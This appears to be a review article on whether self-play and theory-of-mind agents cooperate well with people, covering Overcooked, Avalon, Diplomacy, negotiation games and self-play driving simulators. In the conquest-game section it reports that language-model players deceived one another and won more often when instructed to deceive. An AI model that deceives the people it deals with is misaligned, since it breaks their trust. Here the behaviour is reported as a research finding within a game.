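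In an earlier check with an artificial teammate, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this improvement significant, but each version played only ten games and the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that the module works with agents but fails with people, since it may do little with either.

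Most people did notice a difference between the two versions (77% to 94%, depending on the group), and people felt that the agent understood them better when the module was on. They judged this mainly by whether its actions fitted in with theirs. The agent's share of the work was also about 2 percentage points higher with the module on.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites this study to argue that researchers should stop testing an AI's theory of mind in isolation and study how people and AI systems adapt to each other. Participants' impressions support that advice. The paper also suggests that pretending an AI has theory of mind might hinder collaboration, but the scores don't show this. Teams did worst when both players could send messages, whether or not the module was on, and participants complained that sending messages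 was extra work.

Timing might explain why Lim and colleagues found a large benefit and Zhang and colleagues found none. The planner updates its guess after every action and uses it to choose its next job. The burger agent's descriptions covered general traits, such as a preference for urgent orders, and could be 75 steps old. The fixed program already prioritized the most urgent orders, so the advice may often have added nothing.

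### Predicting hidden cards and hidden thoughts

Two further projects trained agents to predict things they could not see, but tested them only with other agents. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling, 2025) used a small version of the card game Yōkai, in which two players try to sort nine face-down cards into three groups by colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then either reveals a hint card or places one on the table. The other player can often work out a card's colour from these moves without having seen it.

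The researchers trained agents with MAPPO and also trained one of them to predict the colour of every card, using the correct answers from the game. This agent also received its partner's last action as a separate input. It won 48.3% of games, compared with 43.5% for a similar agent without these additions.

The improvement didn't carry over to new partners. When the researchers paired separately trained agents, the success rates of the belief-modelling agent and another agent with a perfect memory fell by 88.5% on average. Training with Other-Play, which shuffles colours and rotates the table, reduced this drop, but the agents then won fewer games with their own partners.

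Ruhdorfer and colleagues also set up a position in which a partner's move implied that an unseen card was blue. An agent that understood this could complete the blue group in one move. The belief-modelling agent, even after training with Other-Play, ranked that move 99th on average among its options, below wrong moves such as joining cards of different colours, which it ranked about 28th.

The extra task is about card colours, not what the partner thinks, so the poor results with strangers don't count directly against partner modelling. They show that how an agent reads the cards can depend on its training partner's habits.

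Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict its partner's thoughts more directly. The model usually writes out some reasoning before it acts. In self-play, the researchers took ten vectors (lists of numbers from inside the network) from the partner's reasoning, and trained the agent to produce ten matching vectors from its own view of the game. The error is

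L = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(ẑ_k, z_k)

where z_k is one of the partner's vectors and ẑ_k is the agent's prediction of it. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so a perfect match gives an error of zero. The game score plays no part in this training. In a real game, the agent first produces its ten vectors, then uses them as context for its own reasoning.

In Overcooked, training the agent to represent its partner's reasoning as vectors raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. A similar model trained to describe that reasoning in words scored 97.6. An agent given the partner's intentions scored 117.7, so the vectors achieved about half the gain that came from knowing them. The researchers suggest that vectors can keep several possibilities open, while a sentence commits the agent to one guess.

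Unlike the Yōkai agent, this one did well with unfamiliar partners. Paired with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that it had not been paired with in training, it scored 17.3 points more on average than the untrained version. With Gemma 4, the gain was 8.3 points. Training also improved its answers to questions about its partner. It correctly predicted the partner's next action 64% of the time, up from 55%, and correctly identified what the partner believed about the agent's goal 52% of the time, up from 42%. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

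These results are encouraging because the agent trained only with a copy of the same model. But the new partners were also language models, which have probably learned from much of the same text as the agent and may reason about a kitchen in similar ways. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not test the agent with people.

### Could a simpler rule do the same job?

Many tasks don't require anyone to think about other minds. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) makes this criticism of ASIST, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. ASIST developed AI advisers that could infer the mental states of people in search-and-rescue teams. The advisers made useful contributions, but their ability to infer mental states had little effect on the outcome because the teams could do well without much social interaction.

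The planner in Lim and colleagues' study is open to the same criticism. As they point out, its behaviour amounts to a simple rule of leaving a job to the other cook when both want it and the other cook is closer. An agent could follow a cruder version that leaves every job to whoever is nearest, without any inference. Nobody tested that agent with people, so the study can't show that the Bayesian calculation was necessary.

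This criticism hardly matters to someone who only wants a helpful partner. The rule helped people, and if two rules do the same thing, the one that needs less computation is better. The criticism matters more for the claim that an agent succeeds because it understands people, and for predictions about harder tasks where the rule would fail.

Gurney argues that theory of mind is worth using only under certain conditions. The players must have different information, since otherwise there is nothing to infer. Complexity also matters. Gurney cites negotiation simulations in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable settings but did harm in simpler ones. On this view, small gains in ordinary Overcooked are weak evidence about theory of mind in general, because both cooks see the whole kitchen and only their plans are hidden.

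However, a more demanding task doesn't guarantee a benefit. Zhang and colleagues designed their burgers to share ingredients, so that a single action would rarely show which burger a person was making. Although this gave the module something to infer, it made no measurable difference, perhaps because it was too slow or too vague. The result still shows that critics of the easy tasks also need evidence from harder ones.

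### Does the agent model the person or itself?

An agent can appear to understand a partner by assuming that the partner is like itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested language models for this kind of projection. They had pairs of models negotiate over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each side had a private table of how many points each issue was worth to it. After 160 negotiations, they gave a model the fixed transcripts and asked it to name one negotiator's top priority.

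The reader had taken no part in the negotiation but had its own points table, which matched the negotiator's true priorities in one condition and reversed them in the other. The transcript was identical in both conditions, so a reader that relied only on it would give the same answer each time. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched the negotiator's and 51.6% when they were reversed. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more or less assertive tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior didn't change it at all.

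Several of the agents tested in games are designed to project their own thinking onto others. The inverse-attention agent assumes that its teammates attend to what it would attend to in their place. Lim and colleagues' planner assumes that people value each job exactly as it does. ToM2Vec learned from a copy of itself, whose thoughts in a given kitchen would often resemble its own. It could therefore have reduced its training error partly by predicting what it would think in the other cook's position.

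Projection is sometimes reasonable. Two cooks who share a score have similar reasons to fetch the next onion, and the planner's assumption worked well enough to help people. ToM2Vec's gains with GPT-5.4 show that its predictions were useful with at least one partner that was not a copy. The reader in the negotiation study did better than the 20% expected from guessing even when its own priorities were misleading, so it was using some of the evidence. That study had only one reader model and no human negotiators, so the 15-point effect may not apply to other systems.

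The danger is greatest when the person wants something different from the agent. An agent that assumes the person shares its goals will then be wrong in a consistent direction, and tests in which both players have the same goal can't reveal this. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for partners with similar and opposed preferences. None of the four studies with people did this, because each gave the person and the agent a shared score.

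### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A test that settled the matter would use one trained agent whose moves depend on an estimate of the person's goal. Each person would play with several versions of it, in random order and without knowing which was which. The versions would differ only in where the estimate came from:

| Version | Source of the estimate | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
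| Full inference | This person's actions so far | The method itself |
| Average person | Typical behaviour of earlier participants | Whether information about this person matters |
| Simple rule | The job nearest to the person | Whether a cheap rule is enough |
| Projection | The goal the agent would have in the person's place | Whether the agent needs to look beyond itself |

The test would keep the practice partners, network, training time, reaction speed and kitchen the same, along with the agent's other inputs, including the person's last action. Otherwise, the benefit of extra information could be mistaken for better inference, which is a problem in the comparison between the inverse-attention and self-attention agents. CECP's prediction task would also need a test of this kind.

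Removing the partner estimate from an agent that has learned to depend on it can make the agent perform worse than it would have if trained without one, as probably happened with DPMT. The test should therefore also include an agent trained without an estimate from the start, with the same partners and the same amount of practice.

The game should also give people private goals, such as a bonus for a dish that only they know about, so that researchers can check the agent's estimates against the real goals. Some of these goals should match the agent's own and some should conflict with them. If full inference beat the other versions only when the goals matched, projection would remain a likely explanation. If it also beat them when the goals conflicted, the agent would have to be learning something from the person's behaviour.

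Such a study would need to be larger than the existing ones. If scores varied as much as they did in the burger game, detecting a 5-point difference between two versions could take up to about 400 people, although fewer would be enough if each person tended to score similarly with both.

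## How do self-trained agents fare with people in games that mix cooperation and competition?

In Overcooked and Hanabi, everyone gets the same score, but in other games a person can be an agent's ally, rival, or both at different times. Agents trained without human data have done well with people in two such games, the video game Capture the Flag and the hidden-role game Avalon. In the seven-player board game Diplomacy, an agent trained without human data got only about an even share of the points when it played with people. Agents whose training kept them close to human play scored about twice as much.

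### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team has a base with a flag. A player scores by carrying the other team's flag home while their own team's flag is in place. Players can also tag an opponent, who then drops any flag they are carrying and restarts at their own base. The team that has scored more after five minutes wins.

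The researchers trained 30 agents together, each for about 450,000 games. For every game, a program picked four agents of similar skill, split them into two pairs and chose a map, usually one the agents had never seen. This counts as self-play in the broad sense, because the agents practised only with others that were learning alongside them.

A game involves thousands of actions but has only one result, and an agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing from so little feedback. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own points for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or seeing a teammate capture it. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximise its points, while population-based training adjusted how many points each event was worth so that agents won more often. Carroll and colleagues later tried population-based training in Overcooked.

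Forty people with experience of similar games took part in five tournaments. After two practice games, each played seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, who could be people or agents. Nobody told them which were which, and they couldn't talk to one another. On maps new to everyone, pairs of people captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than pairs of agents. People beat pairs of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed pairs won about 5% of the time.

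Jaderberg and colleagues take the mixed pairs' wins as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. But an agent could also have won those games mostly by itself. The researchers' own rating system gives a way to check. It adds up the ratings of each team's members and predicts

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is blue's total minus red's. A 5% chance for a mixed pair against two agents puts the person about 510 points below an agent. Two people would then be 1,020 points behind and win about 0.3% of games, which fits with their winning none. The results are therefore what one would expect if each player simply contributed their own skill. They give no sign that mixed pairs suffered from being strangers, but they don't show that the agent made its partner more effective either. The 40 people filled only 280 places in total, so the test could easily have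 missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The agents also reacted faster than people, trying to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559. They were more accurate too, hitting 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

In a separate study, two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents and could talk freely. On one complicated map, the testers learned to win consistently after six hours by sketching the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time, even after 12 hours of practice. The agents evidently had habits that people could exploit, but exploiting them was much harder on unfamiliar maps.

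### Avalon

Unlike in Capture the Flag, where everyone knows the teams, most players in Avalon have to work out who is on which side. Three of the five players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know each other, and one Resistance member, called Merlin, knows who they are. In each round, players take turns proposing two or three people for a mission until a majority approves a proposal. Those people then secretly vote for success or failure, though Resistance members must choose success. A single failure vote makes the mission fail, and everyone learns how many there were but not who cast them. The spies win if three missions fail, and the Resistance wins if three succeed, unless a spy can then identify Merlin.

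*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, an agent for this game. Its planning method, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeatedly simulates the next part of the game. After each pass, it calculates how much better each alternative action would have done and makes the better ones more likely. Simulating to the end of the game would take too long, so neural networks estimate each player's chance of winning from the point where the simulation stops. The researchers trained 45 of these networks without data from human games, starting with the last stages of the game and working backwards.

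DeepRole also keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to assign the roles. If ρ is an assignment and h is everything that has happened in public, then

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × C(h, ρ) × Π P(player i's choices | ρ)

The first factor is the starting probability, which is the same for every assignment. C is 0 if the assignment contradicts the history and 1 otherwise. The last factor is the product of the probabilities that each player would have acted as they did in their assigned role.

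For example, if Ann and Ben go on a mission and it fails with one vote for failure, at least one of them must be a spy. That rules out three of the ten possible pairs of spies. Cara, a Resistance member who stayed behind, also knows she isn't a spy herself, so she has five pairs left to consider. If Ben is in the Resistance, he knows that Ann is a spy.

This kind of deduction is valid whoever the other players are. The last factor is less reliable with people, because DeepRole calculates it from its own strategy. It assumes that people vote roughly as it would in their position, and this kind of projection can mislead an agent about a human partner. In games between agents, removing the deductive step made DeepRole weaker.

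The researchers collected 2,189 games in which people played with DeepRole agents on ProAvalon, a website with many keen players. Participants knew which players were agents and could chat with one another, but DeepRole neither sent nor used messages. The table shows how often a fifth player won after joining four people.

| Role of the fifth player | DeepRole | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 51.4% (37 games) | 40.3% |
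| Spy | 67.4% (43 games) | 59.7% |
| Both roles | 60.0% (80 games) | 48.1% |

Everyone on a team wins or loses together, so these figures measure how much the agent helps its human teammates as well as itself. The researchers conclude that people did better with DeepRole as a teammate than with another person, whichever side they were on. The same figures show that people on the opposing team did worse.

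The evidence for this comes from only the 80 games that had a single agent among four people. DeepRole also happened to be a spy in 54% of those games, rather than the expected 40%, and spies won more often than the Resistance. At 40%, its win rate would have been about 58%, and its lead over a human player would have fallen from 12 points to about 10. That lead is 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

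The results are clearer for games in which the other four players were all DeepRole agents. A fifth DeepRole agent won 46.9% of the time and a person won 38.8%, based on thousands of results. But the fifth agent was playing with copies of itself, so only the person was unfamiliar to the other players.

DeepRole's beliefs about who the spies were provide some further evidence that it could infer people's roles. As a Resistance member playing with four people, it quickly settled on the true spies in games where three missions succeeded, but often failed to identify them in games where three missions failed. Researchers have since calculated optimal strategies for some versions of the game, and *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) gives exact solutions for several with up to six players. These solutions describe ideal play, which may differ from the best way to play with people.

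### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Diplomacy, each player controls one European power and can change allies during the game. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't talk, so they signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Four survivors with 12, 10, 6 and 6 centres would score 46%, 32%, 11% and 11%.

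DORA, the self-play agent that Bakhtin and colleagues tested, beat top human players in the two-player version of Diplomacy and won all 13 of its games as Austria. In the seven-player version, it played against six agents built on data from human games and scored 11%, below an equal share of 14.3%.

The difference comes mainly from allies, which the two-player version doesn't have. That version is zero-sum, so a strong self-play strategy should also work well against a stranger. Each player also writes all the orders for their own side, so an attack always matches the order that supports it.

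With seven players, one player may support another's attack. Suppose two neighbours want to take a province that neither can take alone. Either could attack with the other's support, but if both attack, they block each other, and if both give support, nobody moves. Self-play agents may settle on one choice of attacker and people on the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from human games and continued to consider only moves that people tend to make. It scored 36.3% against the same six opponents. Its learning method was similar to DORA's, so the human data probably accounts for most of the improvement. This agent and DORA each scored very badly when playing alone among copies of the other.

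### A penalty for straying from human play

Starting from human games is not enough by itself, because an agent can drift away from human habits as it continues to train. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* presents Diplodocus, an agent that pays a penalty for drifting, much like the one that kept the Hanabi proxies close to human habits. A clone of human play, with policy τ, serves as the anchor. During self-play, each player maximises

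expected score − λ × D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln[ π(a) / τ(a) ]

Here π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the player favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected score of an action, the best policy is

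π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

Suppose that people in a certain position attack in the north nine times in ten and otherwise in the south. The agent estimates that the north is worth 0.20 points and the south 0.22. These invented numbers give the following probabilities:

| λ | Chance of attacking in the north | Chance of attacking in the south |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 45% |
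| 0.001 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With a strong penalty, the agent mostly follows human habit because attacking in the south is only slightly better. If the south were worth 0.50, the agent would attack there 69% of the time even with λ at 0.1. The penalty therefore matters most when several actions are about equally good, as when players have to pick a convention. The agent can still abandon human habits that lose a lot of points.

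Diplodocus doesn't use the same λ for everyone, because people differ in how well they play. When it plans, it considers players with a strong λ penalty, who act much like the human clone, and players with a weak one, who focus more on their score. It then plays with a weak penalty itself, so it predicts fairly human behaviour from others but is free to take advantage of it.

### The tournament with 62 people

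The researchers tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and participants knew that one was an agent but not which one.

The table includes BRBot, which learned to score as much as possible against copies of human play, and DNVI, which started from human games but had no penalty. The scores with agents come from games with a varied group of other programs. The ranking with people covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games.

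| Agent | Use of human games | Score with agents | Score with people | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, with no very weak settings | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, with some very weak settings | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against a human clone | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | not tested | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

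Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 4-point lead over BRBot is less than one standard error, and the researchers acknowledge that the tournament doesn't clearly show which of the two is better. The tournament also doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. It does show that agents trained with human data can do well among people, and that DORA, which was trained without it, did about as well as an average participant.

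DORA's score of 13% with people is close to an even share, so it did better than its rank suggests. But the same method had beaten top players in the two-player version, so it lost most of its advantage when it needed allies.

Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three chose a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

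### Making deals in words

In full Diplomacy, players can talk privately, and they propose alliances and often break them. Cicero, which Meta described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. It infers other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, chooses a plan, and writes messages that support it. Its planner also uses a human anchor. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues have since applied that idea to driving in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

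Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

A high score in Diplomacy could still come more from tactics than from cooperation. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning ability matters more than coordination in Diplomacy, citing an assessment of Cicero by Wongkamjan and colleagues. The paper introduces a simpler conquest game designed to put more weight on deals.

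Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. They see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation and send troops to help an opponent. No rule enforces their deals, and the first player to reach their goal wins alone.

The agents in this study were general-purpose language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which received the rules and state of the game as text. They had not trained in the game, by self-play or otherwise, so the study doesn't test self-play. It does show how people behave when they make deals with artificial players.

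Forty people from a university played 82 games, each against three agents, and won 41.5% of them. In games without people, the average agent won 22.0% from the same starting positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won 44.6%, not significantly different from the people's win rate.

People were harder bargainers than the agents. The average agent reached a deal in 94% of its negotiations. People did so less often, though the paper gives their rate as 73.5% in one place and 83.5% in another. The difference was clearest in offers of troops, which people promised in about one of every 16 deals and the average agent in more than one of every three.

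People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average agent kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, supports the abstract's claim that people are significantly less reliable partners. Judging by their private reasoning, the models also misled one another, with the average agent sending a deceptive message in about a fifth of its negotiations.

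An agent's win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7% when the researchers instructed it to use deception where necessary, and to 30.9% when they asked it to drive harder bargains. These gains came against other language models, which accept most proposals, so people might be harder to exploit.

O'Neill and colleagues doubt that self-play would prepare agents for opponents with varied goals and weaknesses. Their results suggest that agents that practised only with models like these could learn to expect generous help from their allies, which people rarely gave.

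### Working out a co-player during a game

Another approach is to train an agent to work out how its co-player behaves and adapt during the game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tried this in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent played half the time with another learning agent and half the time with a simple program whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The agent had to work out from its co-player's moves which kind it faced.

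Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. Agents trained only with other learners ended up defecting, as did those given information about their co-player at the start. Cooperation seems to have required agents to work out who the other player was.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in stages. An agent trained against varied opponents learns to adapt within a game. This leaves it open to extortion, in which the other player makes cooperation worthwhile for it but keeps the larger share of the gains. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more. The researchers tested each stage separately and found the expected behaviour.

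The agents were not tested with people. People also adapt during a game, but they may refuse an unfair deal even when accepting it would earn them more, so the same pressures might not lead to cooperation.

### Why did some mixed games go well?

One possible explanation is that fixed teams, clear goals and many rivals leave less room for arbitrary conventions. Players who already know their team and what counts as winning have less to agree on with a partner. Rivals may also exploit predictable habits, as the professional testers did in Capture the Flag. The games fit some parts of this hypothesis better than others. The table covers only agents trained without human data.

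| Game | Teams | How often allies must match an arbitrary choice | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player Diplomacy | None | Never | Beat top players |
| Capture the Flag | Fixed and known | Seldom | Strong teammate and opponent |
| Avalon | Fixed but hidden | Seldom | Probably better than another person |
| Seven-player Diplomacy | Changing alliances | Often | About an even share |
| Hanabi, basic self-play | One shared team | Often | 9 points out of 25 |

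Fixed teams and clear goals can't be enough for self-play agents to play well with people, because Hanabi has both and the agents did badly in it. The number of rivals doesn't explain the pattern either, since self-play gave little advantage in seven-player Diplomacy, which has the most rivals of any game in the table.

The third column fits better. In Capture the Flag, a player can see what their teammate is doing, and can fetch a flag or defend the base without agreeing on anything first. In Avalon, the right vote depends mostly on who the spies are, which is a fact about the game. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, a good move can be worthless if the other player follows a different convention. Six-player poker, where self-play has worked well, also fits, since players have no allies.

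However, these games differ in many other ways. The Capture the Flag agents trained with varied teammates on varied maps, and such variety also helped agents work with people in Overcooked. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* notes that training a population together produced agents that worked well with people in competitive team games, but failed when everyone shared a score. The presence of rivals may explain this difference, but so may the variety of surroundings, because the Overcooked population in that study trained separately in each kitchen.

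The agents' individual skill may also explain their good results. A very strong player can win Capture the Flag for a weak team, but nobody can finish a Hanabi game alone. The agents may therefore have done well because they needed little cooperation rather than because they were good at it.

Changing one rule would help to separate these explanations. A modified Capture the Flag, for instance, could have two identical platforms and count a capture only if both teammates stood on the same one, unable to see each other. If the need to match arbitrary choices explains the results, the agents should keep scoring with their training partners but score much less with people. Their reflexes and training maps would be the same in both cases.

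## How much human data do self-trained drivers need to fit in with human traffic?

Driving also mixes cooperation and competition. Drivers compete for gaps in traffic, but they all want to avoid crashes, and they do so partly by following shared conventions. Agents trained only by self-play can learn to drive in ways that are safe among their own copies but that people would not expect. In one study, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the collisions such agents caused by about two thirds. The other cars in that test were recordings, and no one appears to have published a test of a self-play driver among live human drivers.

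### Safe but alien habits

Two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so agents trained through self-play could learn either convention. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might even learn to drive there in reverse or sideways.

Training also encourages such an agent to hurry, because it discounts later rewards. In the study, pure self-play agents took 38 steps on average to finish a trip and sometimes squeezed through narrow gaps, while agents trained with some human data took 64 and were more likely to let others pass. Each step lasts a tenth of a second and the discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 for arriving is worth 0.99³⁸ = 0.68 after 38 steps but only 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.53 after 64.

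Researchers have tried to make self-trained drivers fit in with human traffic by writing human norms into the reward or by giving the agents examples of human driving.

### GIGAFLOW: human norms without human data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, a single network controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians at once and learns by PPO from all their experience. Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and used no recordings of human drivers.

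The reward has nine terms. Agents gain points for reaching their goals, making progress and following their lane, and lose points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, running red lights and taking too long. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward "minimalistic", while Cornelisse and colleagues regard tuning nine terms by hand as laborious and brittle. The terms contain a good deal of human knowledge about how to drive.

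For example, the researchers themselves supplied the convention about which side of the road to drive on. They mirrored some of the training maps, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the agent can't rely on always keeping right. It has to read each lane's direction from the map, and the reward penalises driving against it.

They also varied the drivers by giving each agent its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some are cautious, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each agent has access to its own weights but not to other agents' weights. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake for no reason. This variety serves much the same purpose as the varied practice partners in Overcooked.

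The trained driver beat the best earlier results on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. The first two rows show scores out of 100, and the last shows the percentage of scenes with a collision.

| Benchmark | How the other cars drive | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | By rules, with some scripted surprises | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | By a following rule, along the lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
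| Waymax, collisions | By a following rule, along recorded human paths | 0.43% | 4.59% |

The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions in Waymax and judged that their driver could have avoided only five.

The abstract describes driving "amidst human drivers", but a program controlled the speed of the other cars in all three benchmarks. In nuPlan and Waymax it was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets

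acceleration = a [ 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)² ]

where a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it considers safe. At half its preferred speed on an empty road, a car accelerates at 1 − 1/16, or 94%, of its maximum. If it is exactly the safe gap behind another car, the result is slightly negative and it brakes gently. The formula covers following another car, but not who should go first when two paths cross.

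In self-play, GIGAFLOW's agent averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. Every vehicle in that test ran the same network, with its settings chosen for safety, so the result doesn't show how the agent would drive among people.

The researchers also measured how closely the agent's movements resembled recorded traffic. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recordings themselves and 0.66 for the best imitation model. GIGAFLOW's driving was recognisably human in some respects, but the scale makes it look closer to human driving than it was, because even cars that never moved scored 0.50.

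### An attempt to build a similar driver

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the GIGAFLOW approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. On CARLA's Longest6 routes, their better model scored 23, compared with GIGAFLOW's 92. Their network was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and was trained much less, and never on CARLA's maps, so the result doesn't show that the approach fails.

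Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction. Some agents drove around the line through the oncoming lane without penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently.

The researchers had deliberately left out any penalty for passing a stop sign. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, the agent gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. Self-play had taught the agent to yield in many cases, but not to stop at an empty junction, because only a human rule requires that.

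### Adding a small sample of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues took the second approach and measured how much human data it needs. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes. Keep only the path of Waymo's own car, which an expert was driving by hand. Two hundred scenes give 30 minutes of driving.
2. Train a clone to predict the driver's next move from the surrounding roads and traffic.
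3. Freeze the clone.
4. Train a new network from scratch by self-play, with a penalty for diverging from the clone. The network controls every road user in the scene. It gets 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

If τ is the clone's policy and π the agent's, training minimises

L = L_PPO + λ × D(τ ‖ π), where D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) ln[ τ(a) / π(a) ]

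L_PPO is PPO's usual loss, and D is averaged over the situations the agent gets into. The weight λ controls how strongly training pushes the agent to act like the clone. When λ is zero, the method is pure self-play, and the researchers set it to 0.075.

Suppose that the clone would wait at a certain junction nine times in ten and otherwise go. These are the penalties for different agents:

| Agent's chance of waiting | D | Penalty, 0.075 × D |
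|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 0.29 |

The penalty grows quickly when the agent gives almost no probability to something that people usually do. The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus has a similar penalty with π and τ swapped. The clone never drives during self-play, unlike the human models used as practice partners in Overcooked.

Most of the agent's driving skill came from self-play. The clone trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of scenes without colliding or leaving the road, while the agent that used this clone as a guide completed 97%.

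### Results in replayed traffic

The main test used 10,000 new scenes. The agent drove one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the agent was moving towards a road user in front of it. For comparison, the researchers included SMART, a model that learns by imitation. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road | Clean completions |
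|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 |
| Pure self-play | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play with clone | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Self-play with clone | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Self-play with clone | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| Self-play with clone | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

Thirty minutes of human data reduced the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7%, and adding more data did not clearly change it. SMART, trained on the same 30 minutes, had an at-fault rate of 12.5%, so the 0.7% rate was not simply due to the recordings being easy to learn from.

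But with 30 minutes of human data, the agent left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. This cancelled out the reduction in collisions, so the agent completed almost the same share of scenes cleanly as it did with no human data. Ten minutes of data made the agent worse overall, raising total collisions from 2.7% to 3.9%.

Most of that rise came from collisions that were not the agent's fault, which went from 0.6% to 2.5%. The agents trained with human data drove more slowly, and a recorded car cannot brake for a slower car in front. A live driver would probably have avoided some of these collisions. But the definition of fault favours a hesitant driver, who is more likely to be hit from behind than to hit someone else.

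The human data also seems to have made at-fault collisions less severe. The largest change in the agent's speed on impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, and the share of impacts above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The published figures for pure self-play are not quite consistent, because so many severe impacts would make the average higher than the reported 2.1 metres per second.

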